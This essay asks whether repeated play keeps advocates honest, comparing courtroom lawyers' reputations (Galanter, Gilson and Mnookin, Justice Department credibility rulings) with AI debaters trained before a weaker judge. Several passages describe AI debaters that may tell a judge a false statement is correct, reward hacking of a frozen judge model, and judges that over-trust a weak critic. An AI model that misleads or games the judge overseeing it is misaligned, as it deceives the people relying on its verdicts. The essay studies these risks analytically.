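# Does repeated play keep advocates honest? Lawyers' reputations and trained AI debaters

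## What a reputation needs before it can reward honesty

Courtroom lawyers argue before the same judges many times, and often against the same opponents. A lawyer who misleads a judge today will probably need that judge's trust again, and many scholars think this gives lawyers a reason to be honest, or at least cooperative. In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, whose verdict decides their reward. Developers train these systems over thousands of debates, so an AI debater also plays repeatedly. Does it have anything like the lawyer's reason to be honest?

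A reputation is what others expect of a player because of its known past conduct. It restrains the player only if those others can later act on it in a way that hurts the player, so repetition alone is not enough. A street vendor who sells to passing tourists makes thousands of similar sales and may still have no reputation to lose, because no buyer comes back or talks to the next.

### Repeat players in court

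The usual terms come from a work of legal sociology, Galanter's (1974) *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. It divides the people and organisations that use the courts into repeat players, who take part in many similar cases and so care about later ones, and one-shotters, who take part in one. Insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies are repeat players. A divorcing spouse, an injured motorist or a person accused of a crime is usually a one-shotter. Galanter meant the two as ends of a scale, and his ideal repeat player also has little at stake in any single case and enough resources to pursue its long-run interests. He pointed out that the destitute alcoholic of the 1970s, who was in court constantly, was too poor to consider the long run.

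Most of the nine advantages he listed for repeat players concern expertise, money and influence over the rules. Two bear on reputation, though neither is a reputation for honesty. Repeat players can build helpful informal relations with the people who staff the courts, and they can build credibility "as a combatant", which means that opponents believe their threats and final offers. His example of informal relations is a small-claims clerk who arranged the calendar around the court's heaviest users, who were creditors. The clerk became more receptive to their side of the story because he knew them and did not know the debtors, although nobody had checked whether the creditors told the truth.

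Galanter comes closer to the subject of honesty in a footnote on the Solicitor General, whose office represents the US government in the Supreme Court. He quotes the political scientist Robert Scigliano, who attributed part of the government's success there to credit the office had built up with the justices by appealing rarely, doing competent work and showing independence from the rest of the executive. Earning this credit meant giving up appeals the office could have brought. It approved appeals in about a tenth of the defeats it could have taken to the Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

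Galanter also observed that lawyers are repeat players even when their clients are not. A defendant who goes to court once in a lifetime is represented by someone who will be back there within days.

### The judge and the opponent

A judge and an opposing lawyer both watch how a lawyer behaves, but they want different things. Honesty toward the judge means not asserting what one believes is false and not misleading the judge about facts or law. American professional rules make much of this a duty. *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, as published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, prohibits a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement to a court or offering evidence the lawyer knows to be false. The lawyer must also disclose directly adverse legal authority from the same jurisdiction if the other side has missed it. Lawyers may still argue for their side and do not have to give the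 judge an impartial account of the law.

Cooperation between opposing advocates is separate from honesty toward the court. Advocates cooperate when they spare each other costly or hostile moves, for instance by agreeing to a delay or leaving a minor exhibit unchallenged. An article in the American Bar Association's Family Advocate explains that the professional rules also treat the two relationships separately, with candor to the court in Rule 3.3 and fairness to the opponent in Rule 3.4.

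Cooperation can help a judge by clearing away points that nobody seriously disputes, but it can also deprive the judge of information. The official comments to Rule 3.3 explain that an advocate ordinarily presents one side because the opponent will present the other. Only when the opponent is absent must the advocate volunteer all the material facts, including the harmful ones. The judge therefore relies on the two sides contesting the case to learn the facts. Two lawyers who hold back against each other might both obey Rule 3.3 and still leave the judge knowing less than if they had fought. Cooperation is collusion when it harms the people the advocates serve or the judge who relies on their conflict.

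Trust between opponents may also have little to do with anyone's record. *Being Part of the "Home Team"*, a survey of attorneys in one state, found that the more embedded attorneys were in their own professional group, the less they trusted outsiders and the less effective they considered negotiations with them. These are the attorneys' own perceptions, and some outsiders may have earned the distrust. Still, the pattern fits the point about Galanter's clerk, that familiarity can produce trust without any test of truthfulness.

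### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. Training is by self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself and improves as its opponent improves. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater recommends a holiday in Bali and the other replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, the judge learns something important that the first answer left out. The judge need not be human. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google DeepMind model both to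 solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a smaller model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking is the exploitation of errors in the judge's verdicts.)

Irving and colleagues noted a limit to the comparison with lawyers. In their version, debaters choose what to argue and may both defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Some later experiments assign the sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater a statement to defend, forbids it to concede and makes winning the primary objective. A debater under these instructions may have to tell the judge that a false statement is correct. This is a harsher position than that of a defence lawyer with a weak case, who can test the prosecution's evidence without asserting anything false.

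### When misleading does not pay

Suppose that misleading the judge brings an advocate a gain g in the present case. With probability p the judge finds out. From the next case on, the advocate is then worse off by v every time, because the judge no longer takes the advocate's word. The advocate values the next case at a fraction δ of the present one, the case after that at δ², and so on. This δ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. The losses after discovery add up to δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which equals δv/(1−δ). Since discovery happens only with probability p, misleading does not pay when

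$$g \le p\cdot\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}.$$

Suppose δ = 0.9 and v = 2, so an advocate who is caught loses 18 in all. If the judge catches one deception in five, the expected loss is 3.6, which is enough to deter a deception that gains 3. If the judge catches one in ten, the expected loss falls to 1.8 and the same deception is worth the risk, even though the advocate is no greedier or less patient. δ would have to rise to about 0.94 to deter it at the lower detection rate. At δ = 0 the right-hand side is zero for any p and v, so the threat of lost trust deters nothing.

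*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral 2005) gives a standard version of this argument. A seller can save effort worth e by shipping a product that does not work, to buyers who would pay 1 for one that does. If buyers stop paying for good after one bad product, the seller has reason to stay honest when δ is greater than e. This is the inequality above when detection is certain, with a gain of e from cheating and a lost profit of 1 − e in each later period. Cabral reserves the word "trust" for this mechanism, in which others expect a player to do something because they can punish it for doing otherwise. He uses "reputation" for cases where others form a belief about what kind of player they face. Judges presumably both punish advocates and form beliefs about them, and "reputation" in its ordinary sense covers both.

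Permanent punishment is a strong assumption, because even careful lawyers sometimes misstate a record, and a judge who never forgave would eventually have no lawyer left to trust. Cabral shows that when honest conduct can look bad by accident, a temporary punishment can be enough to keep a patient player honest. But it deters less than a permanent one. If the judge's distrust lasts only five cases, the loss in the example shrinks from 18 to about 7.4, and at p = 0.2 the largest gain it deters drops from 3.6 to about 1.5.

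The same inequality applies to leniency between opposing advocates, which matters for the comparison between lawyers and debaters. Here the opposing advocate takes the judge's place, and the offence is fighting hard after a long spell of mutual leniency. Then g is what the advocate gains from the sudden attack, v is what the opponent's leniency was worth in each case, and p is the chance that the opponent notices. An opponent notices a hostile motion immediately, so p is close to 1. With the same δ and v as before, leniency holds for values of g up to 18, while honesty toward the judge held only up to 3.6. The comparison is rough because v may differ between the two audiences, but it suggests that repetition may sustain cooperation between opponents more easily than honesty toward the judge. Economists have long applied the same reasoning to firms that fix prices.

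### Five questions about any repeated contest

The inequality depends on several assumptions about the players. Any of them could be false, so each is worth checking in a courtroom or a training run.

1. Does the player keep one identity? In Cabral's example, a seller who can drop a tainted name and start afresh at no cost has no reason to protect it, and the honest arrangement collapses. A new name has to cost more than e/δ before cheating and starting again stops paying. A lawyer's name and licence do this work fairly well, since a new career is expensive. With an AI debater it is less clear what the lasting party would be: the trained weights, the product name or the company.

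2. Does the audience remember? Judges insist that they do. The State Bar of Texas (2016) reported Judge Roy Ferguson's remark to a room full of lawyers: "I remember every lawyer who comes before me." Legal Talk Network's *Building Credibility and Favor with the Judge as Told by a Judge* (2025), a podcast episode with the longtime judge Mark Drummond, comes with a similar warning and adds that judges talk among themselves, so one judge's bad experience can follow a lawyer around the courthouse. This is advice meant to improve lawyers' behaviour, so it probably makes judicial memory sound better than it is. Ferguson also sits in Alpine, a small town, and a judge in a large city may find the feat harder. Even so, a human judge can at least carry a grudge into the next case. The judge model in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues stays frozen throughout training.

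3. Is dishonesty noticed? In the numerical example, halving p was enough to make lying pay. Detection is easiest when the audience can hold a player's words against something it sees later. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a player who announces an intended action and then acts, so anyone who sees both can compare them. A lawyer's claim about a disputed past event may never meet such a test. Trust can make matters worse. In Better Chancery's *Reprise* (2015), a judge describes skimming and signing the papers of lawyers he trusts, while he reads every word from the others. The trusted lawyer has more to lose from a lie, but the judge is also less likely to catch it. An opponent should raise p, and does so only if the judge checks what the opponent says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of AI debaters and judges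 on code and logic problems. In three of them debate helped the judge more than hearing a single adviser did. In the other two the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and once it joined in, the judge checked claims far less often and treated its objections as testimony.

4. Does the player care about later cases? Galanter remarked that a one-shotter can "do his damnedest" without fear of reprisal, because there is no next time. A lawyer about to retire, or one visiting from another state, is in nearly the same position. For an AI debater, the number of debates in training does not settle the matter. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game, and a player can take part in a million games while having no stake in any but the present one.

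5. Does the one who chooses to mislead also bear the loss? The inequality puts g and v in the same pocket, and in court they often sit in different ones. A client who presses a lawyer to shade the truth may win the case and never return. The lawyer then carries the judge's distrust into other people's cases, and by the account in Better Chancery those later clients start at a disadvantage they did nothing to earn. Large organisations have the problem internally. Galanter cites insurance companies that fought big claims they would have done better to settle, because settling would have endangered the career of the employee responsible. In the training of a debater, the equivalent question is whether a misleading sentence in one debate ever lowers the reward that shapes the model's later sentences, and that depends on how the developer assigns the reward.

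## Opposing lawyers who meet again: the litigation game and its tests

In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), the American law professors Gilson and Mnookin argued that people who litigate only once can gain from hiring lawyers who litigate repeatedly. A client whose own promise to play fair would not be believed can hire a lawyer whose reputation makes it believable.

### The litigation game

Gilson and Mnookin start with a dispute without lawyers, in which Able and Baker want a judge to divide $100 between them. Each has some information that helps their own case and some that hurts it. They each give the judge and the other player a sealed envelope at the same time. A player who cooperates includes everything relevant. A player who defects leaves out the damaging information, and the other player must then spend $15 to uncover some of it, but never all. The judge decides based on all the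 information revealed. The real version of this exchange is discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other before trial.

The payoffs in dollars, with Able's first, are:

| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Able discloses** | 50 / 50 | 15 / 70 |
| **Able hides** | 70 / 15 | 35 / 35 |

If both disclose, the judge splits the money evenly and nobody has legal costs. If both hide, the judge still splits it evenly, but each spends $15 on legal costs and keeps $35. If only Able hides, the judge sees all of Baker's weaknesses and only some of Able's, and awards Able $70 and Baker $30. Baker keeps $15 after spending $15 on legal costs.

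Able does better by hiding, whether or not Baker discloses. Hiding brings Able $70 instead of $50 if Baker discloses, and $35 instead of $15 if Baker hides. Baker's position is identical, so both hide and each gets $35, when each could have had $50 if both had disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

When both players hide information, Gilson and Mnookin assume that the judge reaches the same division as with full information, so the harm is $30 of wasted money rather than a wrong verdict. The verdict is wrong only when one player hides information and the other does not. Gilson and Mnookin built the game to explain why litigation costs so much, and we can learn little from it about how often judges get the facts right.

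They also point out that a prisoner's dilemma cannot be zero-sum, because cooperating must increase the players' combined payoff. Able and Baker share $100 if both disclose and only $70 if both hide. AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it is zero-sum, so its debaters have no joint gain to protect unless something else in their training creates one.

### When repetition sustains disclosure

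Now suppose that Able and Baker meet in case after case. Each discloses until the other hides once, and after that both hide for good. With a discount factor δ, a player who always discloses earns 50 in every case, worth 50/(1−δ) in total. A player who hides today earns 70 now and 35 in every later case. Disclosure is at least as good when

$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 70 + \frac{35\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{70-50}{70-35} = \frac{20}{35} \approx 0.57.$$

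This threshold follows from Gilson and Mnookin's payoffs, though they do not calculate it. It is the general condition for deterring misconduct when cheating gains $20, each later case loses $15 and detection is certain. If the opponent notices only half of hidden documents, δ has to reach about 0.73, and if the opponent notices one in five, 0.87. More expensive fights make disclosure easier to sustain. If forcing out information cost $25 instead of $15, the threshold with certain detection would drop to 0.44.

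The discount factor δ here depends on how often the players meet as well as how patient they are. If a lawyer values a dollar next year at 90 cents and faces the same opponent once a year, δ is 0.9 and disclosure holds easily. If they meet every five years, δ is 0.59, which is barely enough. At six years, δ drops to 0.53 and disclosure fails.

A high enough δ makes disclosure possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to hide in every case, hiding is the best reply however patient they are. So of two groups of equally patient lawyers facing the same payoffs, one could settle into disclosing and the other into hiding.

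### Why one lawsuit is too short

A big lawsuit can last for years and involve hundreds of encounters between the two sides, such as document requests, scheduling disputes and motions. Gilson and Mnookin think this repetition is not enough to keep the clients cooperating without relying on anybody's reputation, mainly because both sides can see roughly where the suit will end. At the last encounter neither side has anything left to protect, so both defect. Since both know this, cooperating at the encounter before it gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter.

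Later theorists showed that cooperation can still survive if the players never know which round is the last, or if there are many rounds and each player believes that a few people always cooperate. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that these conditions hold within one lawsuit. They add that the players must know after each round whether the other side cooperated, which is often unclear in litigation. An objection to a document request, for example, may be fair or may be obstruction.

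The clients could try signing a contract to cooperate. They can easily agree on the number of witnesses each may question before trial, but an agreement to disclose everything relevant would be hard to enforce, because a court cannot see what each side has kept back.

### Choosing a lawyer as a commitment

Gilson and Mnookin therefore add a stage before the lawsuit, called the pre-litigation game. Some lawyers have a reputation for cooperating, and others are called gladiators. Each client picks a lawyer and reveals the choice. A client who has picked a cooperative lawyer and sees a gladiator on the other side may then switch to a gladiator at no cost. Once the lawsuit begins, nobody can change lawyers.

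Because Able can switch lawyers, Able loses nothing by moving first and picking a cooperative one. If Baker also picks a cooperative lawyer, each gets 50. If Baker picks a gladiator, Able switches to one and gets 35, the same as if Able had started with a gladiator. The chance to switch therefore eliminates the outcomes in which one side exploits the other.

These rules roughly match how lawsuits begin. The complaint names the plaintiff's lawyer, and the defendant needs a lawyer to answer it. Changing lawyers is cheap in the first weeks. It is still allowed later, but it is expensive because the client must pay someone new to learn the case.

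The economist Thomas Schelling raised a problem with the switching stage. Most clients cannot tell a cooperative lawyer from a gladiator, so they depend on their own lawyer to tell them which kind the other side has hired. A cooperative lawyer who reports a gladiator loses the job, and so has a reason to keep quiet. Gilson and Mnookin answer that the client of a lawyer who keeps quiet will get the worst possible result, recognise it, and ruin the lawyer's reputation. This seems too optimistic for one-shotters. Someone who has never been in court has little to compare a bad result with, and could easily blame the judge or the facts.

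### The fee premium as a bond

A cooperative lawyer needs a reason to stay cooperative. In the middle of a case, a client whose opponent is disclosing everything can gain 20 by having the lawyer hide something, and could offer the lawyer any part of that gain.

Gilson and Mnookin answer that cooperative lawyers can charge more. Two cooperative lawyers save each client 15 compared with two gladiators, so clients should be willing to pay part of that saving as a higher fee. A lawyer earns this premium only while the reputation for cooperation lasts, so the premium works as a bond that the lawyer forfeits by misbehaving.

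Under their payoffs, the bond can be strong. Suppose the premium is 5 per case and the lawyer takes one new case a month. If the lawyer values a dollar next year at 90 cents, δ from one case to the next is about 0.99, and all the future premiums together are worth more than 500. A client in a dispute of this size can offer a bribe of at most 20. But the calculation assumes that lawyers talk to each other, so that every future client hears about the betrayal. If only the wronged opponent held it against the lawyer, and the two met every five years, the loss would be about 7 and a bribe of 20 would succeed.

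It can also fail when one case is far larger than the rest. With a hundred times as much money in dispute, the possible bribe rises to 2,000. Gilson and Mnookin worry about this for lawyers who practise alone, since a big client may supply much of their income. A law firm with many clients can resist more easily, but less so if it pays partners according to the fees they each bring in. The bond also doesn't protect clients from what Gilson and Mnookin call a "conspiracy of agents", in which both lawyers prolong the fight to earn more fees.

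Retirement raises a similar difficulty, because lawyers tend to get their largest cases late in their careers, when the temptation is greatest and they have the fewest years left to benefit from a good reputation. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that this matters much in practice, because people who have cooperated all their lives come to think of themselves as cooperative. A firm that outlasts its members also has reason to protect its reputation for longer.

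American professional rules can make it hard for a lawyer to protect a reputation for cooperation. Suppose two cooperative lawyers are exchanging documents informally, and one client orders its lawyer to withhold an important document that the law does not require them to disclose. A lawyer who obeys will lose that reputation once the other side finds out. The rules in force when Gilson and Mnookin wrote gave the client a strong claim to decide strategy and limited the lawyer's freedom to quit. One lawyer told them he had solved the problem by saying "en garde" to his opponent, who then knew to stop relying on trust. Gilson and Mnookin thought even this might breach the duty to keep a client's confidences. They suggested that clients who hire a cooperative lawyer should agree from the start that the lawyer may withdraw over a disagreement about strategy.

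### What an opponent can see and a court cannot

The bond is useless if nobody notices the misconduct. Gilson and Mnookin borrow a distinction from the economist David Kreps to explain who has to notice. Misconduct is observable when the person it hurts knows with confidence that it happened, and verifiable when that person can prove it to a court.

Suppose a company hands over its correspondence and the opposing lawyer, who knows the case thoroughly, sees that one crucial month is missing. The company replies that nobody wrote any letters that month. The opposing lawyer may be certain this is false but unable to prove it. But lawyers don't need proof to stop trusting someone or to warn colleagues, so they can use reputation to punish misconduct that a court cannot.

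The judge knows the files far less well than the opposing lawyer and may not suspect that anything is missing. Gilson and Mnookin discuss reputation with judges only briefly, near the end. They say that litigators care a great deal about their standing with judges they will see again, and that judges could be powerful enforcers where misconduct is verifiable. But they doubt that it often is, because of the experience with Rule 11, the federal rule that lets judges punish lawyers for some kinds of abusive litigation.

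Their confidence that opposing lawyers can recognise uncooperative conduct is also only partly justified, as their own account of commercial litigation shows. A missing month of letters is fairly clear evidence of it, but two honest lawyers can disagree about whether a colleague has been "too aggressive".

### Commercial litigators and divorce lawyers

By the early 1990s, American lawyers widely complained that large commercial lawsuits had become nastier. Gilson and Mnookin offer two explanations. The first is that the payoffs had changed. In New York in the 1970s, a defendant who lost a contract case paid at most 6 percent interest for the period before judgment, while market rates were 10.5 percent at the end of 1974 and 21.5 percent at the end of 1980. A company that owed money could therefore profit from every month of delay, and a case was most surely delayed when both sides fought.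 For that company the case was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and no lawyer's reputation could have made it want to cooperate.

The other explanation is that the profession had grown too large for lawyers to know each other's reputations. Only 38 American law firms had more than 50 lawyers in the late 1950s, but 508 did by 1985. The largest firm had 169 lawyers in 1968, and the largest in 1993 had 1,662. When the profession was smaller, leading litigators dealt with each other constantly, but their successors met any given opponent too rarely to learn what to expect. A young lawyer who cannot earn a reputation for cooperation has little reason to cooperate.

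Most litigators, however, said that they cooperate until the other side stops, and then respond in kind. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat, and it won a famous computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. If everyone followed it, no one would start a fight, so the litigators' accounts don't explain how fights begin.

Gilson and Mnookin blame misreadings for conflict between opposing lawyers. In Axelrod's tournament, each player knew exactly what the other had done, but a lawyer may mistake a reasonable objection for an attack and retaliate. The two lawyers then keep retaliating in turn until a second mistake happens to end the cycle. Even rare misreadings leave two tit-for-tat players cooperating only about half the time in the long run. Gilson and Mnookin cite a later tournament with such errors, in which tit-for-tat came eighth of 13 and a more forgiving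 strategy won. Complex cases leave more room for misreading, so they should produce more conflict.

California's divorce lawyers are their contrasting case. Divorcing parents can both gain from cooperating, since they usually both want their children to do well and both benefit from lower legal costs. The lawyers are local specialists who face each other repeatedly. Many of the leading ones belong to the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers, a selective professional society whose members meet regularly.

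Mnookin talked with 20 such specialists at a retreat in 1992. The following year he and a colleague arranged long interviews with five Academy members from Northern California, three known for cooperating and two known for fighting. The five all knew each other and largely agreed on who was which. The cooperative ones said that more than half of their income came from cases against other Academy members. With opponents they trusted, they exchanged financial documents informally and seldom demanded sworn testimony. Several regularly turned away clients who wanted a fight. Clients also seemed to sort themselves, because when one spouse hired a lawyer known for fighting, the other was unlikely to approach a cooperative one.

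Five interviews cannot establish much, and Gilson and Mnookin call their evidence only suggestive. Lawyers also have an interest in describing themselves as reasonable. Still, the interviews show that at least some lawyers knew their opponents' reputations and chose their clients and tactics accordingly, as the theory requires.

The evidence on community size is mixed. Divorce practice in Los Angeles and New York seemed more adversarial than in San Francisco, as the theory predicts for larger legal communities. In an earlier study of Chicago lawyers, specialists who met regularly obstructed discovery less against each other than against outsiders, which also fits the theory. But Gilson and Mnookin also heard of Californian communities where divorce lawyers fought much harder than those in far larger places. They attribute this to legal culture, meaning local habits that persist because everyone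 expects them to. This explanation is consistent with the theory, since repeated games allow both good and bad habits to last. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because any town that doesn't fit the prediction about size can be explained by its culture.

### The experiment with hired agents

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the pre-litigation game on 86 Harvard law students. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them. One agent always cooperated, another always defected, and a third played a mixture that the student fixed in advance. Two students with cooperative agents earned $5 each over the ten rounds, and two with defecting agents earned $3 each. If a cooperative agent met a defecting one, the student with the cooperative agent earned $1 and the other earned $7.

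Forty students chose an agent and had to keep it. The other 46 played with the pre-litigation stage, so a student who had picked the cooperative agent could choose again if the opponent had picked a different one. In the first group, 17.5 percent picked the cooperative agent, compared with 76.1 percent in the second. When the mixed agents are counted too, the share of cooperative moves was 39.0 percent in the first group and 80.4 percent in the second.

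The 80.4 percent figure describes the students' first choices. Nine students in the second group faced an agent that was not fully cooperative, and all nine abandoned their own agents. The reported choices imply that about 64 percent of the moves after switching were cooperative, and that 13 of the 23 pairs ended with two cooperative agents. That share of pairs is still far higher than in the first group, where random pairing would have matched two cooperative agents about 3 percent of the time.

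The experiment supports the theory's claim about clients, that they will choose a cooperative representative if they can back out when the other side does not choose one. It does not test the claim about lawyers, because the agents were fixed strategies that clients could not bribe, that had no future fees to lose, and that never met each other again after a case. The students knew that the cooperative agent would cooperate, which real clients are supposed to learn from a lawyer's reputation. Croson and Mnookin say that they tested what follows from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions are realistic.

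### Evidence from real lawsuits

In *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?* (2002), Jason Johnston and Joel Waldfogel looked for the effect in roughly 2,000 federal civil cases filed in Eastern Pennsylvania in 1994. Cases between lawyers who met repeatedly finished sooner and were more likely to settle. This evidence is much closer to the claim that matters because it comes from real opponents with real clients. The main worry about such comparisons is that lawyers who meet often tend to share a specialty, and cases in some specialties are routine and settle quickly whoever handles them.

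*When Friends Become Foes* (Uribe, Sytch and Kim, 2019) reached a less comfortable result. It examined 4,913 American lawsuits over patents, trademarks and copyrights, filed between 2000 and 2015, and focused on opposing lawyers who had once been on the same side, for instance because their firms had represented co-defendants. One might expect such lawyers to trust each other and settle.

When the clients had no special quarrel, cases ended sooner if the opposing lawyers had worked together before. Among clients who had never sued each other, the estimated chance of a trial fell from 19 percent when none of the opposing lawyers had worked together to about 5 percent when all of them had. But if the clients had already fought each other in court, the chance rose to about 27 percent when all the lawyers had worked together. Competition between the clients, in the same industry or over related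 technology, also made past collaboration a source of conflict.

The extreme figures rest on little data, since all the opposing lawyers had worked together in only 34 cases. In a more typical case, where a fifth of the opposing pairs of lawyers had worked together, the chance of a trial was 14 percent if the clients had never litigated against each other and 18 percent if all of them had.

Uribe and colleagues attribute the reversal to clients' suspicion. A company that hates its opponent may doubt the loyalty of a lawyer who used to work alongside the other side's lawyer, so the lawyer proves it by being difficult. To test this, they counted how many entries in each court record mentioned an agreement between the lawyers, such as one to extend a deadline. Former collaborators with hostile clients made fewer agreements. This fits the explanation, but by their estimates the drop in agreements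 accounts for only 8 to 24 percent of the effect on trials and even less of the effect on case length.

Among companies that had sued each other before, having lawyers who were former collaborators was associated with an average loss of more than $120 million in stock market value when the case ended. The pattern doesn't seem to come from lawyers secretly cooperating to run up fees. Lawyers doing that would drag cases out and then settle to keep control of the result, but cases between former collaborators went to trial more often.

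Part of this fits Gilson and Mnookin's theory, which does not predict cooperation between clients who prefer to fight. But the theory also does not predict that such cases would go worse when the lawyers had a friendly history than when they had none. In their account, clients pay extra for a lawyer with a reputation for cooperating with opponents. The patent lawyers also had to protect a reputation for loyalty, which their clients judged. When the two reputations conflicted, the lawyers seem to have protected the one their next job depended on.

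Gilson and Mnookin's theory is about repeat opponents, not former allies. Uribe and colleagues included past opposition between the lawyers as a background variable. Going from no such history to a full one roughly halved the odds of a trial, which agrees with the Pennsylvania finding on settlement, but cases were no shorter and, if anything, lasted longer. The result deserves some caution because lawyers often meet again when the same two clients sue each other again, though the analysis does adjust for past lawsuits between the clients.

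None of these three studies measures honesty toward a judge. The students' game had no judge. The court records show how long a case took, how it ended and how often the lawyers agreed on procedure. A quick settlement could come from a full and honest exchange of documents or from two lawyers quietly dropping awkward questions, and either way the judge may never hear the evidence. Uribe and colleagues come closest to measuring honesty with a minor finding on Rule 11 accusations, which include charges that the other side presented frivolous arguments. These accusations were more common where the lawyers agreed on less, but they appeared in only 130 of the 4,913 cases, too few for a full analysis, and each was one lawyer's complaint about another.

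## The US Justice Department's credibility with federal judges, 2025–2026

The US Department of Justice represents the federal government in court and appears before federal judges more often than any private firm. Judges long trusted its lawyers more than other lawyers, but in 2025 and 2026 a number of judges wrote in rulings that they no longer did. Judges seldom explain publicly whom they trust, so these rulings are unusually direct evidence about a reputation for honesty toward the court. The studies of opposing lawyers did not measure that kind of reputation.

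### What the presumption of regularity saves

Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their jobs properly until someone shows otherwise. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes it as the assumption that the government "follows the rules and tells the truth". Andrew Mergen, who was a Justice Department lawyer for three decades, explained its uses in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'*. The presumption began as a way to fill gaps in the evidence, and it covered companies as well as officials. If a document carried a corporate seal, courts assumed that someone with authority had filed it.

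Mergen's modern example is a decision to build a rocket base. If someone sues because the base would damage the environment, the court reviews the decision using the administrative record, the file of material behind the decision. The government compiles this file, so it could leave out an unfavorable memo. Under the presumption, the court accepts the file as complete unless the challenger produces some evidence that it isn't. Otherwise the two sides could spend months demanding emails and questioning officials about the file before the court reviewed the decision.

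The doctrine is loose, however. *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (Gavoor and Platt, 2022) calls it "elastic". Courts have used it to assume that a file is complete and also that an official had the authority to act. They rarely explain which version they are using, or whether they are only applying the ordinary rule that the person suing has to prove the case.

Judges' habit of taking a government lawyer's word is separate from the presumption, which is about what officials did, although many of the recent rulings treat the two together. Mergen considers doubts about a lawyer's truthfulness the bigger problem. He recalled judges and their clerks saying that they read the government's brief first because they expected it to be truthful and free of hyperbole. A judge who trusts one brief can also save time by using it as a guide to the whole dispute.

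The two also create different incentives. A judge can stop believing a lawyer who has misled the court. But if judges had to presume good faith at the start of each case, whatever happened in the last one, a dishonest department would get the same benefit as an honest one and face no reputational penalty. Clear evidence can overcome the presumption, but that evidence usually concerns the decision being challenged. In several of the rulings from 2025 and 2026, however, judges relied on the government's conduct in other cases.

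### The Solicitor General's winning record

Researchers have studied the department's standing most at the Supreme Court, where the Solicitor General's office argues for the government. The office wins often, and Galanter suggested in a footnote that this was partly because it is restrained in choosing appeals. Political scientists have since tried to measure how much of its success comes from experience.

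Kevin McGuire's *Repeat Players in the Supreme Court* (1995) found that the side with the more experienced Supreme Court lawyer won more often, whatever kind of party the lawyer represented. In a 1998 study, he concluded that experience also explained most of the Solicitor General's advantage. Richard Lazarus's *Advocacy Matters Before and Within the Supreme Court* (2008) described the growth of a small private bar of Supreme Court specialists. These lawyers, many of whom had worked in the Solicitor General's office, were unusually good at persuading the Court to take their cases.

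None of this isolates the effect of credibility. A lawyer who has argued thirty cases knows what worries each justice, probably writes a better brief, and can turn down hopeless appeals. The justices may also trust that lawyer more. All of these advantages grow with the number of appearances, so we can't determine how much each contributes from a link between appearances and wins.

In *The Solicitor General and the United States Supreme Court* (2012), Ryan Black and Ryan Owens compared lawyers from the Solicitor General's office with similar private lawyers in similar cases and found that the office's lawyers won more often. This was true even when the private lawyers had once worked in the office. People don't lose their skill when they change jobs, so part of the advantage seems to come from the office itself. But it may come from something other than a record of honesty. Justices may defer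 to the executive branch on policy, for example. Researchers can also match cases only on features they can measure, which probably don't include the strength of the government's argument.

### Judges who stopped taking the department's word

In 2025 the department sued Oregon for its full voter registration list, including personal data that Oregon law keeps private. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Democracy Docket's *Federal judge rules DOJ can 'no longer' be trusted in voter*, he wrote that the presumption that the department "could be taken at its word" no longer held. He based this on the department's public statements and actions, including some outside the lawsuit.

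Kasubhai's legal reasoning in *Opinion and Order* (2026) depends less on distrust than that sentence suggests. A 1960 civil rights law lets the Attorney General demand election records but requires a statement of the demand's "basis" and "purpose". The department, citing a 1962 appeals court decision, argued that a court could not examine whether its statement was good enough. Kasubhai answered that in 1964 the Supreme Court had let courts look into the government's reasons under a similarly worded law.

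He then found that the department's letter gave no facts suggesting that Oregon had broken any law. The letter's stated purpose was to check how Oregon maintained its voter lists, but the 1960 law was meant to protect the right to vote. The department also cited two other laws, but one allowed states to black out sensitive data and the other did not require them to hand over records. A judge who trusted the department completely could have dismissed the case on the same grounds. The department appealed, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has heard the argument, according to the League of Women Voters.

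Trust mattered more directly in *Singh v. Tsoukaris* (2026), a detention case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. According to the court's first order, Jagpreet Singh, an Indian citizen living in New York, claimed that immigration officers arrested him on 14 February as he drove home from work. Judge Christine O'Hearn later called his detention "blatantly unlawful from the start", Law&Crime reported. The government moved him to a facility in New York after she had ordered his release, according to a review of such rulings by the news organisation ProPublica.

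O'Hearn wrote that her court would "no longer blindly accept statements of fact" from the government and would accept them only under oath, from someone with personal knowledge. Judges normally act on a government lawyer's word about where a detainee is or why officers moved him. In O'Hearn's court, the department now has to find an officer who knows the facts and is willing to swear to them, which takes time even when the lawyer would have told the truth. An advocate whom a judge has stopped trusting can face this kind of delay in each later case.

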